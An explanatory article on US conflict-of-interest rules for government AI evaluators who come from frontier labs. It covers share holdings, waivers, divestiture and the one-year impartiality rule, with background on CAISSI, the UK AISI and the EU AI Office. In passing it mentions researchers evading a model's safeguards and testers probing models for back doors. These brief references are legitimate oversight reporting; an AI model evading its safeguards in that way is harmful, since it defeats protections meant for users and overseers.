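# Conflict-of-interest rules for government AI evaluators who come from frontier labs

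## Who evaluates AI for governments, and why does a past job at a lab matter?

Conflict-of-interest rules for government AI evaluators are the ethics laws and codes that bind people who test advanced AI models on a government's behalf, or who direct or sign off the tests. Many evaluators used to work for labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some arrive owning shares in their old employer, and some later go back. A conflict of interest exists when a private interest or tie could influence an official's judgement, or when a reasonable observer could think that it does.

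The three most important public bodies here are CAISI in the United States, the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom, and the European Commission's AI Office. The American and British bodies test models that labs choose to share with them, while the AI Office has statutory authority.

### The three institutions

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026, after the Trump administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general. Its remit, which NIST sets out in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence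 (CAISSI)*, is to run unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, above all in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for back doors and other hidden behaviour. The remit also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so the institution has a stake in the industry's fortunes regardless of its staff's finances.

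Labs take part voluntarily, and no one has to act on the results. In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) concluded that the centre's tests had little influence when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

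CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Transformer put the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it included half of a two-year federal loan. By its estimate, the British budget is almost six times as large.

CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would be acting director and that the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks. CAISSI still had no permanent director in early November.

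It has also become unclear whom CAISSI's staff answer to. On paper CAISSI reports to the NIST director, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* still said so on 30 September. Two weeks later Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report there to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts all rest on unnamed sources, though sources in different places describe a similar shift towards the White House. Some critics fear that the centre will now soften its findings to suit the technology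 industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. Rules about an individual's shares or past jobs do not address pressure to soften findings.

The centre has also become harder to check from outside, because it seems to have stopped publishing assessments of American models. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. The Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped publishing its research, but that claim is too broad. In December NIST was inviting comments on a CAISI draft about measuring how much AI improves people's performance, and its site carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June. Outsiders can check a published evaluation against its methods and data, but they have to take an unpublished one on trust, so the private interests of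 the people who wrote it matter more.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests leading models before and after release to see, among other things, whether they can help with cyberattacks, how strong their safeguards against misuse are, and whether they behave as their developers intend. It reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Like CAISSI, it cannot compel a lab to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe how fragile this makes its position. In September 2026, they report, the White House asked labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed 17 days later.

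In 2026, AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and technology founder, had replaced him, and that Nate Burnikell, a civil servant, had become chief strategy officer. By 30 November, the institute was describing both men as its directors in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The chair is Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with past stakes in AI companies.

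The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) under the EU AI Act of 2024. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. A lab that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers date only from August 2026. The Commission pays for the office out of the EU budget. When it set the office up in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, many of them lawyers and policy specialists. Lucilla Sioli, a career Commission official, became the office's first director that year.

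### Why governments hire from labs

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute listed five people in its top posts. Three had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the University of Oxford: Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who once ran OpenAI's governance team; Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist; and Chris Summerfield, the research director. Leung has since left the full-time post and become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). There is no public figure for how many of the 100 or more technical staff below the top posts came from labs.

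The American pattern is similar. Fall had worked in government departments and at MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Raman was an engineering dean at Purdue University. But the head of AI safety, at least until the summer of 2026, was Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. His job, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano*, is to "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models". In both countries, the people now in charge come mostly from government, academia or business, while former lab staff hold scientific posts, where they choose the tests and interpret the results. A conflict of interest could do more damage in those scientific posts than in the director's office.

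Governments recruit from labs because that is where most people learn how to train and probe a frontier model. Much of this knowledge is unpublished, such as which safeguards tend to fail, how to draw out a model's capabilities, and what a suspicious result looks like. Former lab staff also attract other recruits. The AI Security Institute advertises its "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford" to applicants. It needs that kind of appeal because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, it pays less than the private sector.

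Some evidence suggests that the expertise helps. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from CAISI. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which also employs well-regarded former lab researchers.

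Recruitment in the United States has stalled. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that in March 2026 CAISI was inviting AI experts to come forward. By the end of September, none of its six teams was hiring. One of the six also brings in researchers through a National Academies fellowship, so some evaluators may not be ordinary employees.

### Four sources of conflict

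A past job at a lab can leave four different things behind, and they call for different treatment.

The most obvious conflict of interest is financial. An evaluator who still owns shares in a lab stands to gain if the lab's new model passes and ships on time. A damning report on a competitor could also raise the value of those shares.

Loyalty is harder to see. An evaluator might accept a former colleague's explanation of an odd result without running the test again. Someone who helped invent a safety technique may be attached to it and slow to notice that it fails. A researcher who left a lab after a quarrel may resent it and test its models more harshly than other labs' models.

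The hope of a future job can also bias an evaluator. Someone who wants to join a lab next year might soften a sentence in this year's report on that lab's model. This can happen with evaluators who have never worked at a lab, so a government could refuse to hire anyone from a lab and still have the problem.

Confidential knowledge is the last of the four. An evaluator who once worked for one lab could read a rival's unreleased test results and then return to the first lab knowing the rival's weaknesses. Knowledge can also distort the testing. Someone who remembers a former employer's unfixed flaw may test for it right away, while other labs' flaws go unnoticed because nobody on the team has worked at those labs. This skews the comparison between labs even if the evaluator is entirely honest.

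Ethics officials also sort conflicts by how close they are to causing harm. In an actual conflict, a private interest bears on the official's current work, as when an official who owns shares in a lab tests that lab's model. A potential conflict would become actual if the official's duties changed, as when the same shareholder develops standards but could move to model testing. An apparent conflict is one that a reasonable outsider would suspect, whether or not the interest has any effect. Suppose a former employee has sold all their shares, tests the old employer's model fairly and gives it a good report. Rivals may still doubt the result, which would make the evaluation less useful.

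These terms describe a person's situation and don't accuse anyone of misconduct. Someone who owns shares in a lab they are assigned to evaluate has an actual conflict, however scrupulous their work.

### What it means to own part of a lab

Labs pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that is often awkward to dispose of. Employees usually earn their shares over time. Shares they have fully earned are vested, and they normally lose the unvested ones when they leave. Suppose a researcher receives 4,000 shares that vest evenly over four years and leaves for a government post after two and a half. The researcher keeps 2,500 shares and forfeits 1,500. At $200 a share, the new evaluator holds $500,000 of the former employer's stock. If the lab lets the other 1,500 shares continue to vest, the financial tie is stronger, because the evaluator is earning equity from the lab while testing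 its models.

An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance. When the share price is $200, exercising an option to buy at $150 brings a gain of $50. If the price then falls to $150, a shareholder loses a quarter of the holding's value, but exercising the option would no longer bring any gain. Options can therefore give an evaluator a stronger financial interest in a lab's success than shares of the same value. They also complicate leaving a lab, since many companies give departing employees only a limited time to buy, and buying takes cash and can trigger a tax bill.

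How easily the evaluator can sell shares depends on whether they are publicly traded. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is listed on the stock market, so a former employee can normally sell its shares on any trading day. Shares in a privately held company have no such market, and the company usually restricts who can buy them. Staff then wait for a sale organised by the company, often called a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors buy shares at a fixed price during a limited period. The company decides when the sale happens, how much each person may sell and whether former employees may take part. If it capped sales at a fifth of each holding, the researcher with 2,500 shares could sell 500 and would still own 2,000. An evaluator may therefore need the cooperation of the company whose models are being tested to remove a conflict of interest.

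A stock market listing solves this only after a delay, because existing shareholders commonly agree to a lock-up, a period of often about six months after the listing when they may not sell. During those months, the shares have a public price that can jump on news, including news of a government safety finding, but the owner can't sell in response.

### The basic remedies

Disclosure means telling the employer, and sometimes the public, about an interest or tie. It does not change anyone's incentives, but the other remedies depend on it because an ethics office cannot manage a holding it does not know about.

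Divestment is selling or giving up a financial interest to remove the conflict it creates. It does not change an evaluator's loyalty, ambition or knowledge.

Recusal means taking no part in a particular piece of official work because of a conflict of interest. It can address any of the four sources of conflict, but because there are only a handful of leading labs, a head of testing who is recused from work on one of them cannot do a good part of the job.

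A waiver is written permission for someone to work on a matter despite a financial interest that would otherwise disqualify them. The official who grants it accepts the conflict to get that person's skill.

A cooling-off period is a fixed time after a job change during which a person may not do certain work. It can keep a new evaluator away from a former employer's models, or delay or limit a departing evaluator's work for a lab. Confidential knowledge outlasts many of these periods, though much of it also becomes outdated because AI models age within months.

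## Can a US evaluator keep shares in a lab?

A US government evaluator may own shares in a lab. But if the shares are unlisted or worth more than $15,000, the law generally requires the evaluator to stay out of tests of that lab's models, sell the shares or get a waiver.

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which the official knows that they or certain connected people have a financial interest. Prosecutors don't have to show that the interest changed the outcome. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful breach. Few cases reach court. By August 2026, TRAC's page for *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* listed two prosecutions in that fiscal year. In practice, the law works mainly through the advice that ethics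 officials give before work begins.

The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees executive-branch ethics rules, explains each element with worked examples in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009). The examples involve drugs, meat packing and computer maintenance, so applying them to AI testing requires some analogy.

### The elements, applied to a model test

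An employee participates personally by taking a direct part in a matter, which includes actively supervising a subordinate who does the work. The participation is substantial if it matters to the result, and a single act of approval can be enough. The researcher who designs the cyberattack tests for a new model and the team leader who signs the report both meet the two conditions. The office gives the example of a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company under investigation and tells the investigators how many people they may hire. Her role is too peripheral to count as substantial, and the same is presumably true of a CAISI administrator who books computing time. A colleague who comments on a draft report is harder to classify, because the importance of the comment matters as well as the effort that went into it.

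A particular matter is official work that focuses on the interests of specific people or companies, or of a small and identifiable class of them. A test of a named model clearly qualifies, as does a regulation that applies only to meat packers, but a safety rule for every US employer does not.

The exemptions for small holdings depend on a narrower category, the party matter, which the 2021 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations calls a "particular matter involving specific parties". It can be a proceeding, application, contract, investigation or similar matter, and it typically concerns the parties' legal rights, or a transaction or related set of transactions between identified parties. A CAISI test doesn't determine anyone's legal rights, but a test under a signed agreement with a lab looks like a transaction between identified parties. A test of a Chinese model that CAISI has downloaded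 fits the definition less well, though it could still count as an investigation. A guideline for developers of frontier models would be a general matter, which the regulation calls a "particular matter of general applicability". Security advice for every business that uses AI would probably fall outside section 208.

The work must also have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest, which is the requirement an evaluator would have most room to dispute. An effect is direct if a close causal link connects the official work to the gain or loss. It is predictable if the possibility is real and not speculative, however small the sum. An evaluator could argue that a test has no foreseeable effect on a lab's value, because the lab can release its model whatever CAISI finds. The evaluator could also cite Transformer's conclusion that the centre's tests had little influence on the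 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

But those controls also show how much a safety finding can cost a lab. Nusca (2026) reported in *Anthropic rushes to put out its latest fire in Washington* that the administration barred foreign users from both models after Amazon researchers showed that they could evade some of Fable's safeguards. CAISI looks for similar weaknesses. An ethics official has to decide whether an evaluator can keep shares before the test begins, without knowing what it will find, and would have good reason to treat a loss as a real possibility.

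A fixed pension differs from shares, which gain or lose value with the company. In another of the office's examples, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency used to work for a waste company and will receive $500 a month from its pension plan. He may check the company's compliance without breaching section 208, because nothing suggests that his work will affect its ability to pay him. A separate rule still requires him to consider whether a reasonable person would doubt his impartiality, and it also restricts work on a recent employer's affairs for a year.

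Section 208 also treats the interests of some other people and organisations as the official's own, including those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an organisation that the official serves as a director or employee, and anyone with whom the official is negotiating about a job. If an evaluator's husband works at Anthropic and owns its stock, the evaluator has a financial interest in Anthropic. A salary alone may not create one. The office gives the example of a government lawyer who can work on a case against his wife's employer because she has no shares or profit-related bonus and the case is unlikely to affect her job. Few spouses at labs will be in that position, since labs pay their staff partly in equity. The list does not cover shares owned by an unmarried partner or an adult child, although these could influence an evaluator just as strongly.

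### Who has to comply

Section 208 covers every executive-branch employee, including CAISI's permanent staff. It also covers special government employees, who are temporary officials, paid or unpaid, serving no more than 130 days in any 365-day period.

Other people who work with the centre are harder to classify. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered experts federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations through non-profits, but NIST did not specify which ethics rules would apply to each.

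Staff on loan from universities and non-profits often come under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which treats them as federal employees under section 208. They usually remain employees of their home institution, so its financial interests count as theirs. The ethics office makes an exception for people on leave from a university, who may work on general matters that affect it only as one university among many. A professor on leave could therefore help to write a testing guideline that affects all universities, but could not help to design a grant programme that only two or three universities, including the professor's own, could realistically win. The exception does not extend to non-profits or companies. All the financial interests of a lab would therefore count as those of an evaluator on leave from it, even if the evaluator owned no shares.

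Guest researchers who stay on an outside payroll and contractors' staff are not ordinarily federal employees, so Section 208 does not normally apply to them. Any limit on their shares has to come from the research agreement or contract. Without such a term, a contractor's engineer could own $150,000 of a lab's stock and run a test that it would be a crime for a government employee with the same holding to run. The government employee who supervises the engineer and signs the report must still comply with Section 208.

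### How small a holding is small enough?

The Office of Government Ethics exempts small holdings because it considers them unlikely to sway anyone. In 2002, it raised the limit for matters involving specific parties from $5,000 to $15,000 and added an exemption for holdings in companies affected by a matter without being parties to it (*Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, 2002). The limits for company stock are as follows.

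| Official work | Limit on publicly traded stock | Example in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Party matter, stock in a party | $15,000 in total | Testing the model of a lab whose stock the evaluator owns |
| Party matter, stock in an affected company that is not a party | $25,000 in all affected companies, including the parties | Testing a competitor's model |
| General matter | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all affected companies | Drafting a guideline for frontier developers |

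Each limit applies to the combined holdings of the official, their spouse and any minor children. If an official and their spouse each hold $8,000 in one company, their combined $16,000 is over the limit for a party matter.

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). At that price, the first limit lets an evaluator own up to 180 shares, worth $14,940, and still test Anthropic's models. One more share would bring the holding to $15,023 and bar the evaluator from testing them.

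The value of a holding can cross the $15,000 limit within hours. At the first public trade, at $111.50, the 180 shares were worth $20,070, which put their owner over the limit. Five days later the stock closed at $81.91, and the same shares were worth $14,744. The ban applies once an official knows that the holding is above the limit, and the official must then withdraw, sell the excess or get a waiver. The ethics office suggests giving a broker a standing order to sell whenever the value passes the limit. An evaluator close to the limit would do well to place one, since a test can last for weeks and someone who withdraws halfway leaves a gap in the team.

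Several other labs are publicly traded or belong to a company that is. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Microsoft and Meta develop models themselves. xAI is part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 and closed its first day at about $161, according to Nusca. At that price, the limit is 93 shares. Section 208 applies regardless of the size of the gain or loss, so shares in a conglomerate such as Alphabet still fall under it, even though one model test may barely move the share price.

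The exemptions apply only to publicly traded stock, so $500 of stock in a private lab is a disqualifying interest even though $14,000 of Anthropic stock is not. The distinction is practical, because an unlisted share has no daily price to compare with a limit, but it disqualifies people whose stake is trivial. As long as OpenAI stays private, the rule will affect former employees who kept their shares.

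Listing may not solve the problem for every kind of equity either. The regulation's definition of a security includes common stock, preferred stock and bonds, but does not mention options or unvested share awards. Both can still be financial interests, because the regulation defines a financial interest as the potential for gain or loss. An evaluator with 100 unvested Anthropic shares therefore seems to have a disqualifying interest that no exemption covers, while a colleague with 100 ordinary shares is exempt.

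The rules are looser for funds. An official may own any amount of a diversified mutual fund and still work on matters that affect the companies in it. This matters more now that Anthropic is entering the big stock indexes, because many people will own a little of it through their savings. Novaknown reported that the index provider MSCI would add it on 30 November. For funds that specialise in a single industry, such as technology, an official may hold up to $50,000 and still work on matters that affect companies in that industry.

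### Owning one lab and testing its rival

Suppose an evaluator owns $20,000 of Anthropic stock and CAISI asks for help testing an OpenAI model. Anthropic has no part in the test, but it could gain customers if the model does badly.

The ethics office has considered a close parallel, in which an adviser to the Food and Drug Administration reviews a new lung cancer drug and owns $20,000 of stock in the company that makes the only similar drug on the market. Approval would cut that company's sales, so the office treats the stock as a financial interest in the review. It still allows the adviser to take part, because the company is not a party and the stock is worth less than $25,000. On this reasoning, the evaluator may test the OpenAI model. At $83 a share, an evaluator could own up to 301 Anthropic shares and still test it.

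An evaluator's combined holdings can disqualify them even if their stock in the tested company is below the limit. For example, an evaluator with $12,000 of Alphabet stock and $14,000 of Anthropic stock might be due to test a Google DeepMind model. The Alphabet stock is below the $15,000 limit for parties. But if the test would also affect Anthropic, the evaluator cannot take part, because the two holdings total $26,000, which is above the combined limit for all affected companies.

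The case is harder if the rival is unlisted, because no exemption applies and the answer depends on whether the test would affect the rival directly and predictably. In the drug example there were only two products, so a loss for one was plainly a gain for the other. In AI, several labs compete, and customers who leave one could go to any of the others. An evaluator with shares in a small private lab could reasonably argue that a test of Google's model would not predictably affect that lab. The argument is much weaker if the two labs dominate a market, such as coding tools, or if the report compares their models directly. Because the penalty is criminal, it is sensible to get an ethics official's view before taking part in the test.

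Under the regulation, an evaluator who has to withdraw should notify whoever assigned the work, but usually doesn't have to provide a written statement. A lab may therefore have no record to request if it wants to check that an evaluator with shares in a rival stayed out of its test.

### Waivers

To get a waiver, an official must fully disclose the disqualifying interest to the person responsible for their appointment. That person may then decide, in writing and before the work begins, that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the official's integrity. They can consider the value of the holding, its share of the official's wealth, how much discretion the job involves, how sensitive the matter is and how badly the government needs the official. The official's good character is not a valid reason. The test is looser for members of federal advisory committees, for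 whom the government only has to certify that its need for the person outweighs the potential conflict.

The agency must consult the Office of Government Ethics when practicable and send it a copy of the waiver, but the office has no veto. The public can ask the agency for a copy, but the agency may remove some information from it.

The best-known recipient in AI policy is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that his term ended in March 2026, when he had used up his 130 days. He kept his position at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, while in government.

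The White House gave David Sacks, its AI and crypto adviser, conflict-of-interest waivers for both subjects in 2025. Before the crypto waiver, dated 5 March, he and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own (Fortune, 2025). He kept stakes in private crypto companies. The White House considered these stakes not substantial because they made up less than 3.8% of his investments, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Warren objected that outsiders could not check the figure because his financial disclosure form was not public.

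According to a White House memo that Axios (2025) reported on in June, David Sacks was selling his stakes in leading AI companies such as xAI and Meta. He kept much more in AI than in crypto. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation, counted 708 of his technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance.

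Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments at great cost to himself. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. The first point is fair, since he did sell his stakes in some of the companies that his work affected most. The second is hard to reconcile with the law, because the ethics office advises on waivers but does not approve them, and an official with no conflict would not need one. The crypto waiver, as Warren quoted it, left the decision to the White House's "sound discretion".

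If an agency gives a lot of weight to the share of a person's wealth, the test can make a researcher look more compromised than a billionaire with a much larger holding. For someone with $1 billion of investments, the 3.8% figure comes to $38 million. A researcher who left Anthropic with 2,500 shares has $207,500 of stock at the listing price, which could well be most of that person's savings. Agencies can also consider the dollar value, and they should do so for an evaluator.

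Sacks worked mostly on broad policy, but an evaluator works on one company's product at a time, so an investigator at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, is a closer comparison. Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026) described a waiver that let an SEC investigator, whose name was blacked out, own stock in companies under investigation. The waiver alarmed ethics experts. It suggests that an agency could let a lab shareholder test that lab's models, and that outsiders might not learn who the shareholder was.

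Waivers are not especially rare. The Campaign Legal Center (2025), a watchdog group, reported that the ethics office had recorded about 155 between the start of the Trump administration and July 2025. The group was still waiting for copies from several departments, including Commerce, CAISI's parent department.

A waiver to test Anthropic's models would be hard to justify for an evaluator with $207,500 of Anthropic stock. The holding is large, the evaluator has wide discretion over which tests to run, and the agency can usually assign the person to another lab's models. A waiver would be much easier to justify for someone with a few hundred dollars of unlisted shares and a rare skill, such as testing whether a model can help design a pathogen. In that case, it would correct for how harsh the rule on unlisted stock is.

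### Selling, and the tax on selling

Selling the shares ends the ban under section 208 immediately. An official may sell voluntarily, and an agency can order a sale if it finds a substantial conflict with the person's duties. Some agencies ban certain holdings outright, and the exemptions for small amounts do not apply to those holdings.

Tax is often the obstacle to selling. An early employee's shares may be worth many times their original value, and selling them all at once would bring a large capital gains tax bill. Congress therefore created the certificate of divestiture, which lets an official postpone the tax. The Office of Government Ethics issues it when a sale is reasonably necessary to comply with ethics rules. An official who sells before receiving the certificate cannot postpone the tax.

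Section 1043 of the tax code sets the other conditions. Executive branch employees, their spouses and their minor children qualify, but special government employees do not. Sacks therefore could not have used a certificate, which helps to explain why he described selling as so costly. The seller has 60 days to reinvest the proceeds in US government bonds or a type of diversified fund that the ethics office permits. The tax is due when the seller disposes of the new investment.

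Suppose the researcher's 2,500 Anthropic shares were worth $20 each when they vested. Selling them at $83 brings in $207,500, of which $157,500 is gain. At a 20% rate, the tax on that gain would be $31,500. With a certificate, the researcher can defer all of the tax by putting the full $207,500 into a diversified fund. If the researcher reinvests only $150,000, they owe tax on the remaining $57,500 straight away.

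A certificate doesn't help a researcher who cannot sell. After its listing, Anthropic let employees and some other insiders sell 10% of their locked-up shares immediately, and employees can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. If the same terms apply to former staff, the researcher could sell 250 shares at first and 875 more after the results. The remaining 1,375 would be worth $114,125 at the listing price, more than seven times the limit for a party matter. Until the rest of the lock-up ends, the researcher would have to avoid working on Anthropic's models or get a waiver. A researcher with shares in a private lab could wait years for a tender offer.

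Unvested shares are even harder to deal with because the evaluator can't sell them yet. Section 209 of the criminal code bars outside payment for government work, but it allows an official to remain in a former employer's genuine stock bonus plan. A lab could therefore let a departing researcher's shares keep vesting, but the researcher would still have a financial interest in the lab under section 208. A certificate of divestiture would not help with the income tax due as shares vest, because it covers only capital gains. The evaluator can end the conflict by giving up the unvested shares, but they may be worth more than several years of government salary.

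## Can a US evaluator test a former employer's models once the shares are sold?

For the first year after leaving the lab, an evaluator usually cannot test its models unless an agency official authorises it. Selling the shares ends the ban under section 208, but not the restrictions that come from the old job. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government*, US conflict-of-interest rules mostly concern what officials own and do now, and only a few limited ones concern earlier jobs. The most important of these for an evaluator is the impartiality rule. Another can bar evaluators from testing the lab's models for two years if the lab made them a special payment when they left.

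### The one-year rule

The impartiality rule is section 2635.502 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) gives its text and examples. Officials have a "covered relationship" with anyone they worked for in the past year, including as a consultant or contractor. An academic who did a few weeks of paid safety testing for a lab in that time therefore has a covered relationship with it, just as a long-serving employee would.

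The rule applies when the former employer is a party to the official work, as a lab would be when its models are tested under a signed agreement. The official then has to consider whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question their impartiality. If so, the official should not take part unless the agency authorizes it. A breach can lead to discipline but is not in itself a crime.

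The year runs from the day the person resigned from the lab. Someone who leaves in January and joins CAISI in July has six months left. But under the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), the covered relationship continues past the year for as long as the lab still owes the person a bonus, severance payment or deferred pay. This applies even to a fixed sum, which would not normally cause a problem under section 208.

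The rule also covers some people whom section 208 leaves out. It applies to the financial interests of everyone in the official's household, including an unmarried partner, and the official has a covered relationship with the employers of their parents and adult children.

### When would a reasonable person object?

One of the office's examples resembles the case of an evaluator who has sold all their shares. An engineer resigns as vice president of an electronics company to join the Federal Aviation Administration and cuts all financial ties with the company. If the engineer then helps to run a contract on which the company is a subcontractor, they should still expect people to question their impartiality.

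Not every tie matters this much. A Defense Department employee who tests a contractor's avionics may continue after their adult child joins the contractor's human resources division, because the child's work has nothing to do with avionics. By the same reasoning, an evaluator whose daughter recruits staff for OpenAI could probably test OpenAI's models, but not if she built the safeguards that the evaluator is trying to break. An evaluator who worked on Google Maps until last spring could make a similar argument for testing a Google DeepMind model, but it would be weaker because the tie is the evaluator's own.

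Another example involves no covered relationship. The head of a Defense Department office is testing a new jet engine, and their lifelong best friend runs the manufacturer's aviation division and is responsible for promoting the engine. The Office of Government Ethics thinks the tester could justifiably conclude that a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. Similarly, an AI evaluator who left a lab three years ago may still be close friends with the person launching its next model.

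However, the jet engine example depends on the tester raising the friendship. Under the rule, the agency can make its own finding only about household finances and the listed relationships, which do not include friendship. A supervisor who learns of the friendship can still give the work to someone else.

The rule also applies to evaluators who left a lab on bad terms, since a reasonable person could expect them to be too harsh. But under a note to the rule, officials need not withdraw because of their political, religious or moral views. A researcher who quit because they thought the lab was reckless would therefore have to consider recusal because of the recent job, but not because of the opinion. The job stops counting after a year, even if the researcher's opinion is just as strong.

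### Authorising the work anyway

Evaluators first judge their own impartiality and may ask a supervisor or ethics official for help. The "agency designee", an official the agency has authorized to decide these cases, makes the final decision. The designee can step in even if the evaluator hasn't asked.

Even if a reasonable person would have doubts, the designee can authorise the work when the government's interest in the evaluator's participation outweighs the concern. The rule lists six factors the designee may consider. The applications to AI below are illustrations.

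| Factor | How it could apply to a model test |
|---|---|
| Nature of the relationship | A former head of safety has a closer tie to a lab than someone who advised it for a month |
| Effect on the lab's finances | A finding that could delay a launch matters more than a check on a minor update |
| The evaluator's role and discretion | Choosing the attacks and interpreting the results leaves more room for bias than running a fixed script |
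| Sensitivity of the matter | A test of whether a model helps to make biological weapons is more sensitive than a test of its arithmetic |
| Difficulty of reassigning the work | Only one person on the team may be able to judge the biology |
| Adjustments to the evaluator's duties | A colleague with no tie to the lab could score the answers and write the conclusions |

An evaluator's reputation for honesty is irrelevant, as it is for a section 208 waiver, though this may seem unfair to an honest person. The rule exists partly to protect outsiders' confidence in the agency's work, and outsiders cannot check whether an evaluator is honest.

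In the office's example, the Securities and Exchange Commission assigns a new employee to an insider trading investigation of the brokerage house where they recently worked. Because the investigation is so sensitive, the designee may be unable to authorise the employee to take part, even though the employee has cut all financial ties. The designee might still let the employee review one of the brokerage's routine filings.

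Testing a former employer's flagship model before release is closer to the investigation, because it relies on the evaluator's judgement and a bad result could cost the lab a lot of money. Rerunning an automated test to confirm that the lab has fixed a known bug is more like reviewing the filing. The comparison is imperfect, because labs volunteer for CAISI's tests and nobody is accusing them of a crime, but an outsider would have much the same reason to doubt a favourable result.

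CAISI's best argument for an authorisation would often be that nobody else can do the work. The office accepts a version of this argument for a tax auditor whose child takes a junior management job at the company under audit. The auditor may finish because the audit is nearly complete, nobody else knows the case as well, and other officials will review it. A small testing centre that hires from a handful of labs could make this argument for many of its staff. The argument would be more convincing if someone without a tie to the lab also reviewed the work, as in the tax case.

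An evaluator who accepts an authorisation cannot later withdraw over the same tie, so anyone with doubts should raise them before the test begins.

The *Overview* on the CustomsMobile website reproduces a provision under which a section 208 exemption also permits work that the impartiality rule would otherwise restrict. Read literally, the provision would let a former employee who kept $14,000 of a listed lab's stock test its models immediately, while a colleague who sold every share would have to wait a year. Because that result would be absurd, the provision presumably resolves only the doubts about impartiality that arise from the stock, and an ethics official would be wise to read it that way.

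### Few written records

Recusals under the impartiality rule, like those under section 208, usually need no paperwork. The rule requires a written statement only if an ethics official or the person assigning the work asks for one, or if the evaluator needs one to show compliance with a formal ethics agreement. The designee puts an authorisation in writing only if they choose to or the evaluator asks, but section 208 waivers must be in writing.

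A journalist could file a freedom-of-information request to find out how many CAISI staff have permission to test their former employers' models, but the request can only produce documents that exist. If CAISI replied that it had no records, the journalist could not tell whether nobody had a conflict, everyone with a conflict had recused themselves, or an official had approved the work orally.

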